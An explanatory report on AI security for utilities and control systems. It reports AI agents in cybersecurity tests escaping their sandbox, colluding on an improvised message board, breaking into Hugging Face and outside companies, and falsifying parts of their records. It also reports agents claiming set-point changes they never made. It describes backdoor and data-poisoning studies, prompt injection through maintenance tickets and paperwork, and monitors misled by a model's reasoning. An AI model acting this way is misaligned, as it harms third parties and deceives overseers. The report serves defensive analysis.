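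In one case the false forecast overestimated solar power, so the batteries did not charge enough beforehand, the grid bought electricity at peak prices, and electric cars were not fully charged. The effect on voltage was smaller. On average, the share of voltages outside the permitted range rose from 0.14% to 0.48%. But if the grid had no way to limit car charging in real time, the software found no workable plan. Two anomaly detectors were no better than chance at detecting the poisoned data.

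Chen and colleagues assume that their attacker cannot see inside the forecasting model. But their method trains the model and the trigger together, which seems to suit a dishonest forecasting company better than an outsider who can only edit some records.

Much smaller amounts of poison can be enough in intrusion detection, where a model labels network traffic as harmless or malicious. *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) used a combination of a connection's duration and packet timing as the trigger. Poisoning one training sample in 50,000 gave the backdoor an average success rate of 80% for password-guessing attacks. With one in 20,000, it worked every time for two other types of attack. Intruders can often choose the timing of their own traffic, so this kind of trigger may be easy to produce.

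### The 250-document study

A utility or its supplier could, in principle, check the records that the models in these experiments learn from. Large language models learn from vast amounts of text, much of it from the public web, where anyone can post. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of that text, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison.

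Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found otherwise in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI developer Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch. The models ranged from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones were trained on proportionally more text. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish.

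The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, models of every size tested produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Larger models seem to learn more from each example, which offsets the extra clean text.

Gibberish is a nearly harmless payload and easy to spot. The largest model tested was also small compared with leading commercial systems. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore warns against concluding that 250 documents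 could teach a leading model to steal data.

A follow-up partly answers both doubts. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the initial training text of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor, which was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program when a trigger appeared, survived this clean training. One trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, which could occur in that company's normal work. Given 32 tries per request, the largest agent issued the malicious command at least once for 93% of requests with this trigger, and for about 10% of requests where the trigger was a rare string of symbols.

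This took far more poisoned text, however. The main experiments poisoned 0.1% of the training text, or roughly half a million documents. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare string, the success rate was 1.4%. So teaching a model a harmful action seems to take many more poisoned documents than teaching it to produce gibberish, at least for models this small. But the success rate rose with model size, and nobody has published the same test on a leading commercial model.

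The number of poisoned documents is also an incomplete measure of the danger. In fine-tuning experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model, *Pick Your Poison* (2026) kept the number of poisoned examples fixed and changed only which examples it used. The attack's success rate ranged from 3% to 80%.

These numbers do not apply to a model that sets chemical doses from sensor readings. They matter when a utility uses a language model, for instance to sort security alerts. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) demonstrated that poisoning can make a model misclassify such alerts. The utility has no practical way to check the data used in a language model's initial training.

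### Provenance, reference data and rollback

**Data provenance** is a record of where each piece of data came from and who has changed it. CISA's example of a well-planned AI project includes protecting pooled data and logging every access and change. A tamper-proof log would expose someone who edits the historian, but not the attacker in the tank example, because it would correctly show that the level sensor sent 3.15 metres and that nobody altered the figure afterwards. Poisoned web text is also hard to filter out. Hu and colleagues' most effective poison was ordinary prose that stated the malicious rule as a fact, so it had few features a filter could detect.

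**Held-out reference data** is a trusted set of records that engineers keep out of training and use to test each new version. If the tank's reference set contains only normal readings, the poisoned detector will pass with no false alarms. If the set includes a false report of 4.00 metres, the detector will fail after the fifth round, and with a false report of 3.40 metres it would fail after the second. The set also goes out of date as the plant changes, and whoever updates it can let in poisoned records.

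Testing a model on reference data is least effective at detecting backdoors, because the data will almost never contain the trigger. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored 58.5% on general tests, compared with 58.3% for clean models, and never issued the malicious command in tests on ordinary command-line tasks.

**Rollback** means restoring an earlier version of the model. The operator has to know which version is clean, and slow poisoning makes that hard to tell. If the utility in the example keeps only the two versions before the current one, with thresholds of 3.83 and 3.65 metres, both are already poisoned. Going back further also discards what the model has learned about real changes in the plant. The next retraining may bring the problem back unless someone removes the false readings from the archive.

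An operator can also try to remove a backdoor from the model itself. *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* used fine-pruning, which removes the parts of a neural network that are barely active on clean data and then retrains the rest. This cut the backdoor's effectiveness by up to 99% but did not guarantee its removal. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) cites an argument that no one can guarantee a model is free of backdoors.

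*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) reports more encouraging results for language models. Defenders given labelled examples comparable to the attacker's own learned to recognise the triggers almost as accurately as the backdoored model did. But a utility would first need many examples of the trigger, and it may not see any until the attacker uses the trigger.

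## Model files, software libraries and vendors as routes of attack

A utility that buys a language model has no practical way to check the text it was trained on, and much else in AI products is just as hard to inspect. Suppose a pump manufacturer sells a monitoring product that reads vibration data and tells staff in plain English which pump to repair. The manufacturer probably took a base model from an AI developer, fine-tuned it (trained it further) on repair records, and packaged it with many open-source libraries. An integrator, a contractor that fits products from different vendors into one plant, then connected the product to the pumps.

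| Link in the chain | What the operator may be able to check | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Its name and version, if the vendor discloses them | The training data |
| Fine-tuning data | Whether the vendor uses the operator's own records | Other customers' records and labels |
| Model file | Whether it matches the file the vendor released | Who could alter it before release |
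| Software libraries | A list of them, if the vendor supplies one | Flaws that nobody has reported yet |
| Serving software, which runs the model and answers requests | Its version and connections, if it runs on site | Almost everything, if it runs in a cloud |
| Cloud host | The location and the contract | Which staff can reach the machines |
| Equipment vendor | Release notes and contract terms | How it builds and protects its updates |
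| Integrator | Its accounts and remote sessions at the plant | The security of its own computers |

Most of these checks depend on the vendor's cooperation. CISA advises operators to agree with the AI manufacturer, the equipment supplier and the integrator on who is responsible for what. It also warns that a secretive vendor can leave an operator unaware of functions that connect to outside systems or change how engineers work.

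Published lists of AI threats cover the AI supply chain unevenly. In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) rate the supply-chain coverage of three well-known lists, including NIST's, as partial. They work for Cisco and give its own framework full marks in every category, so the comparison is hardly neutral.

### Files that run code when someone loads them

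Loading a model file can run an attacker's code, even though a trained model is mostly a long list of numbers. Many developers save models in pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding the data. The computer follows those instructions when it loads the file, and they can include commands that have nothing to do with the model. The attack needs no trigger, and the model doesn't have to work. The commands run with the same access as the engineer who loaded the file.

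Scanners catch some of these files. The security firm Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) describes an attack called nullifAI, in which malicious models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models, used an unusual compression format to get past a common scanner. The firm links it to a flaw in the robotics library LeRobot, disclosed on 29 April 2026, that also involved pickle. Newer formats such as safetensors close this route by storing only the numbers and their labels, though a model in a safe format can still have a backdoor.

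Models often come with scripts that install or start them, and those can be malicious too. In May 2026 someone set up a Hugging Face page that looked like OpenAI's. According to CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending, Delivered Rust Infostealer* (2026), the page topped the site's list of trending projects and delivered a program that searched victims' computers for access keys, sent them to the attackers and deleted itself. CipherWatch says the page reached 244,000 users, though some may not have run the program.

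If one of those users worked for the pump manufacturer, a stolen key might let the attackers publish an altered model under the manufacturer's name. The plant's operators would then receive it from a supplier they trust.

### Libraries, packages and serving software

Attackers also target the software libraries used with a model. In typosquatting, they publish a malicious package under a name similar to a popular package's, so that developers install it by mistake. According to another notice from Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), researchers at the security company HiddenLayer found that the fake OpenAI page shared infrastructure with a typosquatting campaign on npm, a public collection of JavaScript packages. The notice suggests a coordinated attacker but names no group.

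Genuine libraries can also be dangerous. Rankiteo, a company that scores security incidents, lists a critical flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading and running models. The flaw lets an attacker run code. A vendor that built its product on a vulnerable version would pass the flaw on to every customer.

To limit contact with public sites, many companies keep copies of approved packages on an internal server. OpenAI used JFrog's Artifactory for this. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got Artifactory to store their own software under the name of a trusted container image, a ready-to-run software bundle. Any computer that requested the trusted image could have received the agents' version, but OpenAI found no evidence that any did. Other companies also use Artifactory, and Willison (2026) notes that the release notes for a later version credit OpenAI with reporting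 eight vulnerabilities.

Serving software is exposed because it must accept data from other computers. An attacker who finds a flaw in it can ignore the model. In the best-documented recent case, the same OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face through software that serves datasets rather than models.

### Updates and vendor connections

Vendors can also add AI to equipment that the operator already owns. A routine update could add a model to a controller that passed a security review five years ago, along with a connection to the vendor's cloud that the review did not cover. CISA presents built-in AI as an emerging trend among industrial vendors, not as a route that attackers have already used.

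Vendor connections are a more familiar problem. A vendor that can log in to adjust a model can usually reach other equipment on the same network, and so can anyone who steals the vendor's password. CISA recommends that the plant push data out to the AI system, so that the system never has standing access to the control network. This suits the pump monitor, which only needs readings, but it helps less with a model that sets chemical doses, because the dose settings have to be sent back into the plant.

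OpenAI's experience also shows the risk of indirect connections. Its agents had no direct internet access, only permission to install software through Artifactory, but they used Artifactory to reach the internet. A control network that gets its updates through an internal server has a similar weak point.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The pump manufacturer may well have downloaded its base model from Hugging Face or used a library that Hugging Face maintains. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems.

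OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tasks that test how well a model can find and exploit software flaws, and had disabled some safeguards to see the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model trained for persistence and for working with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells, also took part with reduced safeguards.

OpenAI had an early warning on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning its research network. The staff on call traced the scanning to ExploitGym but advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents kept administrator access to Artifactory until they overloaded it on 4 July. OpenAI took that installation offline, blocked the flaw they had used and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. The agents found another way out within two days.

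Three outside researchers, two from the AI evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, later spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board they had improvised inside Artifactory (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

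Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the benchmark. To pass, an agent had to retrieve a secret string, called a flag, from the software it was attacking. The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without attacking anything, but they believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. As far as the researchers know, OpenAI had never built such a check, so the calculated flags would have been enough to pass.

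Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a timeline published a month before METR's findings, gives a different motive. In the summary quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company infers that the agents were trying to steal the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues probably had better evidence, because they could read the agents' reasoning as well as their actions. But they had about 1,300 very long transcripts and left much of the analysis to AI tools they describe as often unreliable. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record.

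The agents got into Hugging Face by uploading a malicious dataset. On 10 July one of them found 14 users' access tokens exposed in a public dataset, and the next day an agent published the malicious one. When Hugging Face's servers processed it, they returned confidential data, including credentials for the company's production systems. A second flaw let the agents run their own commands. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from controlling a single process to having administrator access in several groups of servers.

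Ordinary mistakes helped the agents. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a configuration error gave one shared account far more access than it needed. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that the agents relied mainly on exposed credentials once they could run code. They used stolen network credentials to connect an outside computer to Hugging Face's private network, and they got around the protection on its source code. An attacker who stole an integrator's credentials could enter a plant's network in much the same way.

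Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) three days later, it knew that an AI system had carried out the attack but not whose system it was. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July, after finding Hugging Face credentials among their files.

Hugging Face first tried to investigate the attack with commercial AI models, but the vendors' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It switched to an open model running on its own computers, and now advises other defenders to have one ready before an incident.

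### What the agents reached and what users could check

The agents ran code on 41 of the servers' worker processes, downloaded four private code repositories and read an internal database. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 of their attempts to reach stored credentials and keys, but the agents still opened one store containing 136 keys. Hugging Face found no access to customer content beyond five datasets that appeared to relate to the cybersecurity tests.

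For anyone who downloads models, it matters more whether the agents changed anything, which they had permission to do. Hugging Face reported no tampering with public models or datasets, and said that its published packages and container images matched their expected fingerprints. According to noze, Hugging Face's review also found no unauthorised changes to its source code. OpenAI later reported that the agents modified a private code repository and proposed the change for inclusion, which triggered an automated test, but that the change never became part of a release. The two accounts are consistent if Hugging Face meant changes that remained in its code or reached users, which is how Dubach summarises the finding.

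These assurances come from the companies involved. Hugging Face had help from outside forensic specialists, but METR studied the agents' behaviour, not the files on the site.

Users could check some things themselves. Hugging Face advised people to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. A company that had downloaded a model in June and recorded its fingerprint could download the same version again and compare the fingerprints. infosecge (2026) recommends keeping an internal register of approved fingerprints for this purpose. A company that first downloaded the model in August had no earlier fingerprint to compare, so it needed one from another source, ideally the model's developer. The pump manufacturer's customers could check very little unless the manufacturer told them which model it used.

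Even an intact fingerprint register would not always reveal the misuse of a stolen token. An attacker can use a developer's token to publish a new version that looks like a legitimate update, and a legitimate update would also change the fingerprint. The developer would have to confirm that the update was genuine.

### Hashes and signatures

The fingerprint is a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single number in a model changes the hash completely, and with a modern method it is practically impossible to make another file with the same hash. If the pump manufacturer publishes the hash of its model, the operator can compare it with the hash of the file it received. But if an attacker replaces both the file and the published hash, the two will still match.

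A digital signature makes that harder. The manufacturer signs the hash with a private key, which it keeps secret, and the operator checks the signature with the matching public key. If the check succeeds, the holder of the private key signed the file and nobody has changed it since.

A signature proves who signed a model file and that the file has not changed since, but it does not show that the model is free of a backdoor. If someone poisoned the repair records before the manufacturer fine-tuned the model on them, the manufacturer would unknowingly sign a poisoned model. That model would pass the operator's signature check because the file would be the one the manufacturer signed.

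Signatures also depend on the security of the signing keys and of the software that checks the signatures. Both failed in the July attack, although the signatures were on tokens that give users access to a system, not on models. At Hugging Face, the agents found a signing key and used it to make tokens that the company's systems accepted as valid. At OpenAI, an agent had earlier given Artifactory a forged token with an invalid signature, and because of a flaw, Artifactory returned a valid token with administrator rights. If a pump manufacturer keeps its signing key on the same server as its updates, one break-in could compromise both.

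### Bills of materials

A hash is useful only if the operator knows which files to check. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a list of the components in a software product. CISA argued in 2023 that such lists should include AI models and their data, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) followed it in May 2026 with a set of minimum elements. It groups them into seven clusters:

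| Cluster | Examples of what it records |
|---|---|
| Metadata | Who wrote the list, when and with which tool; the author's signature |
| System | Components, version, data flows and outside services |
| Models | Producer, version, hash, parent model and known weaknesses |
| Datasets | Origin, collection and labelling methods, hash and sensitivity |
| Infrastructure | Supporting software, and a link to any list of hardware |
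| Security | Protective measures, certifications and where to find known vulnerabilities |
| Performance | Measures of resistance to manipulation, uptime and response time |

A software bill of materials helps most when someone discovers a flaw. If the flaw is in the Transformers library, an operator with a bill of materials for each product can search for the affected version. Otherwise, it has to ask every vendor and wait for answers. Operators could not have learned of the Artifactory flaws from these lists before July, because nobody had reported them.

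The G7 elements also help an operator check a model file. The list contains the model's hash, and the signature in the metadata covers the list, so an operator that trusts the list's author can check the file against that hash. But the author may not be the company that made the model, and an author without access to the model file should enter the hash as "unknown". A pump manufacturer that calls a model on another company's server could therefore follow the guidance and still give its customers no hash to check.

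The working group considered an entry for a system's level of autonomy, which would help an operator judge how much damage a compromise could do. It decided against a separate entry, partly because countries may deal with autonomy through safety requirements. An operator would therefore have to look elsewhere in the list, or ask the vendor, to learn whether a product only recommends repairs or can also stop a pump.

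The minimum elements are voluntary, and the working group acknowledges that a bill of materials is not enough by itself. Tools have to use it to search for known vulnerabilities, and someone has to act on the results. WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Release Joint Guidance* still recommends bills of materials to water utilities because they can show which outside services an AI product depends on and which data it uses.

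Separate guidance covers the basic component list for all software. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), published with agencies from several other countries on 29 July, replaces a US document from 2021. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026) applies to AI software and to software that customers use over the internet. Including the latter matters because operators have no files to inspect when a model runs in a vendor's cloud.

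### What operators can demand from vendors

CISA's advice on AI in industrial systems goes beyond asking for a list of components. It tells operators to demand that vendors:

- describe every AI feature in the contract, and explain how the product uses AI;
- disclose where the models in the product came from and who hosts them;
- warn customers on finding signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, even if the cause is not a security flaw;
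- accept a written policy on how they may use the operator's data, including where they store it and whether they may train on it;
- say whether the product can run on the operator's premises, or at least without constant access to the internet or the vendor's cloud;
- let the operator switch AI features on and off, under conditions that the contract specifies.

For cloud services, CISA also wants contracts to cover access controls, incident response and the operator's right to audit. It points out that a foreign vendor may have to obey its own government's instructions even when they conflict with the customer's interests.

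This is guidance, so a vendor can refuse. A national power company may be able to insist on these terms, but a small water utility that needs a replacement controller probably has little leverage, especially if the few available suppliers all sell the same kind of product. Operators can also insist more easily before a purchase than after an update adds AI to equipment that will stay in place for twenty years.

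Running the model on site removes the constant connection to the vendor and gives the operator a file it can check. It also makes the operator responsible for installing updates and protecting the computer that runs the model. Running the model on site does not undo any changes an attacker made to it at the vendor before delivery.

The off switch could limit the damage from a model compromised by any route, provided the plant can run without the model. CISA tells operators to make sure any process using AI can return to conventional automation or manual control. For the pump monitor, this could mean going back to scheduled inspections. If a model sets the speed of the pumps, the older control program has to stay installed and tested, and the switch has to work when the vendor's cloud is unavailable or under an attacker's control.

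## Language-model assistants and agents connected to control systems

A language model that monitors pumps and gives advice in plain English may also process repair notes, manuals and vendor notices. An attacker can insert an instruction into any of these, and if the model can call tools, that instruction can trigger an action.

### Instructions and data in the same channel

Conventional control software keeps commands apart from data, so a controller won't treat a turbidity reading as a command to open a valve. A language model, by contrast, receives its standing instructions, the user's question and any documents it has looked up as one long sequence of text. Developers train models to give some parts more authority than others, but the format doesn't enforce this ranking. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026), a study of safety checks for power grid agents, describes the separation of instructions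 from data as an unsolved problem.

An agent calls a tool by writing a structured request, such as a command name and a value. Ordinary software then carries out the request with the agent's credentials, so an attacker who can put text where the agent will read it may not need any credentials. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) reviews the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools and data, and rates prompt injection as most severe when text from an unvetted source triggers a powerful tool.

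Security specialists call an agent misused in this way a "confused deputy". *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with five other agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, gives the example of an agent that installs software updates. An insider asks it to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, regardless of who asked. In another example from the guidance, the audit trail looks legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every step.

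### What one planted ticket can do

Suppose a water utility lets contractors file maintenance tickets online. An attacker with a stolen contractor login reports a noisy pump and adds a sentence meant for any AI system that reads the ticket. The attack then goes as follows:

1. The ticket joins hundreds of others in the maintenance database.
2. An engineer asks the utility's assistant to summarise the open tickets.
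3. The assistant retrieves them, which puts the attacker's sentence into the model's input next to the engineer's request.
4. The model follows the sentence as an instruction, or repeats a false claim in it as a fact.

What happens next depends on the assistant's permissions.

| Design | What the planted text can produce | What still stands between it and the equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only assistant | A misleading summary or recommendation | A person who decides whether to act on it |
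| Assistant that drafts changes | A harmful change waiting for approval | The approver, and any automatic checks |
| Agent that writes set-points (the target values a controller tries to hold) | A harmful command | Limits enforced outside the model |

A read-only assistant can still cause damage. Thapa and colleagues describe a grid assistant that draws on a compromised manual and recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action. The operator, short of time and worn out by alerts, accepts the advice because it seems to follow procedure.

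*Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) describes an example of the drafting design. Its model proposes which power lines to disconnect, in a fixed format that existing grid software can check. A fixed format alone offers little protection. In Rafy's example, a tampered work order instructs an agent to disconnect a heavily loaded line to clear a diagnostic code. The resulting command is valid but could overload other lines or cut off part of the grid.

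A harmful command may also have no effect. *PLCBench* (2026), which tests whether agents with access to real industrial controllers can cause lasting physical effects, points out that the controller's own program may overwrite the value the command sets, or that the value may not matter to the process.

Researchers have measured the fourth step most directly. Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, planted instructions in six kinds of industrial paperwork task, one of which turned sensor logs and technicians' notes into maintenance work orders. The attacks succeeded in 65% of all 3,000 trials and in 64% of the maintenance trials. In the maintenance trials, instructions to falsify a detail worked 97% of the time, but those to leave something out worked only 27%.

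The choice of model mattered more than the task. Average attack success rates ranged from about 11% against a Claude Sonnet model to 90% against Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The Claude model still accepted 45% of the falsifications. Watson and colleagues suggest that a false correction is much harder to recognise than an order to ignore all previous instructions, because people often tell a model that a figure is wrong and needs changing.

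These rates are probably too high for a current assistant that only reads tickets. Some of the attacks were in the prompt itself, and those worked 73% of the time, compared with 57% for attacks hidden in a document. The other models were GPT-4o and small open models, all of them old by late 2026. An attack counted as a success if the expected text appeared in the output, whether or not an engineer would have believed it.

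### Agents in simulated control rooms and a real plant

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether messages could push a simulated nuclear plant into an unsafe state. Five copies of one language model played the control-room crew, including a senior operator and an independent safety adviser. The attacker could send up to ten messages per session, either posing as an outside body, a manager or a vendor, or speaking through a compromised AI assistant. An attack succeeded if the plant lost any of six critical safety functions, which the simulator determined without using another model as a judge.

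Lee and colleagues replayed the same 149 attack sessions against four models. Between 8.7% and 12.1% succeeded, depending on the model. The models failed on different attacks. Fifty sessions defeated at least one model, but none defeated all four. Requiring several different models to agree might therefore make a plant much harder to attack, though they treat this as a best case because a real attacker could adapt.

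In a larger experiment, the attacker generated new messages for each model. GPT-5.4 mini lost a safety function in 23.7% of sessions and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 37.5%. In the replay, Claude had done slightly better than GPT (8.7% against 11.4%), so a utility that relied on a single score could pick the wrong model.

The effects of added protections were just as hard to predict. Ten guardrails, including a two-person check and a rule that actions must cite a procedure, lowered GPT's failure rate from 27.1% to 20.2%, but Claude's rose slightly, from 36.4% to 38.5%. This is possibly because the guardrails act on properly structured requests, while Claude more often put harmful content in unstructured text. The simulator was abstract and text-based, and all four models were smaller ones, so the percentages are weak evidence of failure rates at a real reactor. The finding that a guardrail can help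 one model and not another seems more likely to apply there.

Newer models did better in a grid experiment. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, asked Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 to decide whether solar plants on a simulated local grid could export more power. Exporting too much would push the voltage above its limit. An attacker had falsified the solar plants' data so that dangerous requests looked safe. The agents could also read customers' electricity meters, which the attacker did not control, and in at least 89% of cases they checked these meters without being told to. None of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests pushed the voltage above the limit.

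Xia then added a note, supposedly from the company that manages the solar plants, stating that verification was unnecessary. Haiku approved 2 of 29 unsafe requests without reading any meters. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters, all in the wrong places, and Opus approved none. An accidental error in the utility's records did about as much harm as the note. When the records listed a solar plant on the wrong phase (one of the three circuits of the supply), Haiku broke the limit in 4 of 23 unsafe cases, Sonnet in one and Opus in none.

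When nothing was wrong, the agents' caution led them to release only 68% to 76% of the power that the grid could safely have taken.

In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let agents change set-points at a real plant in South Korea that supplies very dry air to a test chamber. The plant is a research facility, but it uses commercial machinery and several groups depend on it daily. In 14 runs without attacks, the agents brought the humidity or temperature into the target range 12 times.

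Separate software checked every command and refused 25 of 61. Fifteen tried to change a set-point that the agent had no permission to change, nine exceeded a limit on total change, and one exceeded the limit on a single step. The refusals make the agents look more reckless than they were, because the researchers had deliberately not told them which set-point they could change. But they do show that an agent with a goal and some knowledge of the plant will try to change whatever seems connected to that goal.

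In at least four runs, an agent reported changes that it had not made. In one of them, it issued no commands for more than three hours but reported five set-point changes, along with confirmed readings for four of them. When it noticed that the set-point had not moved, it attributed the problem to the plant. An operator relying on its messages would have been misinformed about the plant's state for most of the morning, even though no attacker was involved.

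### Anthropic's four incidents

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. None of the incidents happened in a utility. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) covered three of them, and the company found the fourth in a later search.

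In each test, a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a flag. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at the outside firm that built the tests had left the connection open.

- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
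- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- **An internal research model** broke into other organisations' accounts. It had decided that it was using a replica of the entire internet, and it stopped once it worked out that the systems were real.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems in January 2026 after failing to abort its task.

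Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept calling the internet a simulation. In September, after studying the first three incidents more closely, Anthropic judged that the models' behaviour was also at fault, because they had explained away evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers restarted the model partway through the incident and edited what it saw. When they added stronger hints that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but barely changed its actions. Only unmistakable proof stopped it. Fresh copies of the model that saw the same outputs without the task history were much more likely to read them as coming from a real system. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about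 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

A utility's maintenance assistant differs greatly from the models in these tests, which were told to attack something and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its products. Anthropic considers similar behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. METR has agreed to investigate independently, which matters because most of the analysis so far comes from the models' developer.

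An agent can cause a security incident without an attacker if it has a goal, a working connection and a false description of its surroundings. Nobody outside attacked these models, and nobody tricked them with planted text. OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face without an outside attacker. Utilities often test new software on a copy of the control system first. If someone connects that copy to the live network by mistake, a prompt that says the system is a simulation offers no protection and may encourage the agent to continue.

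### Limiting what the agent can do

The most dependable defences don't require the model to recognise an attack. One is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions its task needs. An assistant that summarises tickets, for example, needs only read access to the ticket database. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that checking permissions only when an agent starts up lets an attacker exploit an outdated approval, so the system should check them at every request.

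**Separating untrusted text from actions** takes more design work. One model could read the ticket and fill in a form with fixed fields, such as the pump number and a fault code. A second component with access to tools would see only the form. *Neuro-Agentic Control* (2026) applies a similar restriction to a simulated water plant, where the model can choose only how much to drain from a tank and for how long. The form has no field for the attacker's sentence but would still accept a false pump number, so this defence should work better against planted orders than against the falsifications that Watson and colleagues found so effective.

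One-way data export lets the assistant receive plant data but not write to a controller. It does not prevent misleading recommendations, and it does not block maintenance tickets, which usually start on the business side of the network.

Filters that look for suspicious phrases are weaker. In Rafy's simulation of a 14-bus grid, a text filter stopped only half of the unsafe commands because it missed disguised instructions and ones planted in a retrieved procedure. Of the 500 simulated attacks, 421 produced an unsafe command, but Rafy set that rate in advance and used no language model, so it doesn't measure how easily agents fall for attacks.

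TwinGridShield, Rafy's own defence, ignores the text and calculates what each command would do to the grid. It approved none of the 421 unsafe commands, but the same calculation had defined which commands were unsafe, so a perfect score was almost inevitable. When the power lines' real capacity was 20% lower than the value used in the calculation, it approved 30% of the unsafe commands.

In Xia's experiment, one check approved 95% of unsafe requests because it relied on the same falsified solar data as the agent. Xia's alternative check took four readings from customers' meters and added the voltage rise that the request would cause. It approved 3.1% of unsafe requests, or 20% when the attacker designed the false data to defeat it. It also rejected 22% of safe requests, though Xia deliberately chose requests close to the voltage limit.

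Xia also tried giving the agents this check as a tool. They used it in at least 93% of cases, and making it compulsory did not reduce violations, because nearly all the remaining ones came from errors in the check. However, a scripted agent that never used the tool caused 72 violations, and requiring the check prevented all of them, so a compulsory check is still a sensible precaution.

### Can people approve every change?

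CISA advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. Operators could have someone approve each change, but approval becomes a weaker check as the number of requests grows. If an agent proposed a new chemical dose every five minutes, a slower pace than the Hwaseong model can manage, someone would have to approve 288 changes a day for a single process. Because nearly all of them would be fine, people would learn to approve them without reading them.

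The approver also needs to know whether a request is sound. If the explanation comes from the agent, planted text may have influenced it, or it may be as unreliable as the reports from Joo and Kim's agents. In NRT-Bench, attacks that tried to manipulate the approval process succeeded in 37.5% of sessions against GPT-5.4 mini and 49.2% against Claude Haiku 4.5, but a set of fixed rules stood in for the human approver. None of these experiments tested trained operators on a long queue of requests, so how quickly their attention would fade is unknown.

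A second AI model could screen the queue, but the same false account can mislead both models. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact. They missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify everything as simulated. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably.

It is probably better to use fixed limits for routine changes and send people only the exceptions. Rafy's and Xia's checks both pass refused commands to a human operator. The limits still have to be fairly accurate, because at Xia's rejection rate, 100 safe requests near the voltage limit would produce about 22 needless referrals.

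### The case for wider use

CISA's guidance states that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in industrial environments, because they can invent plausible but false information. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

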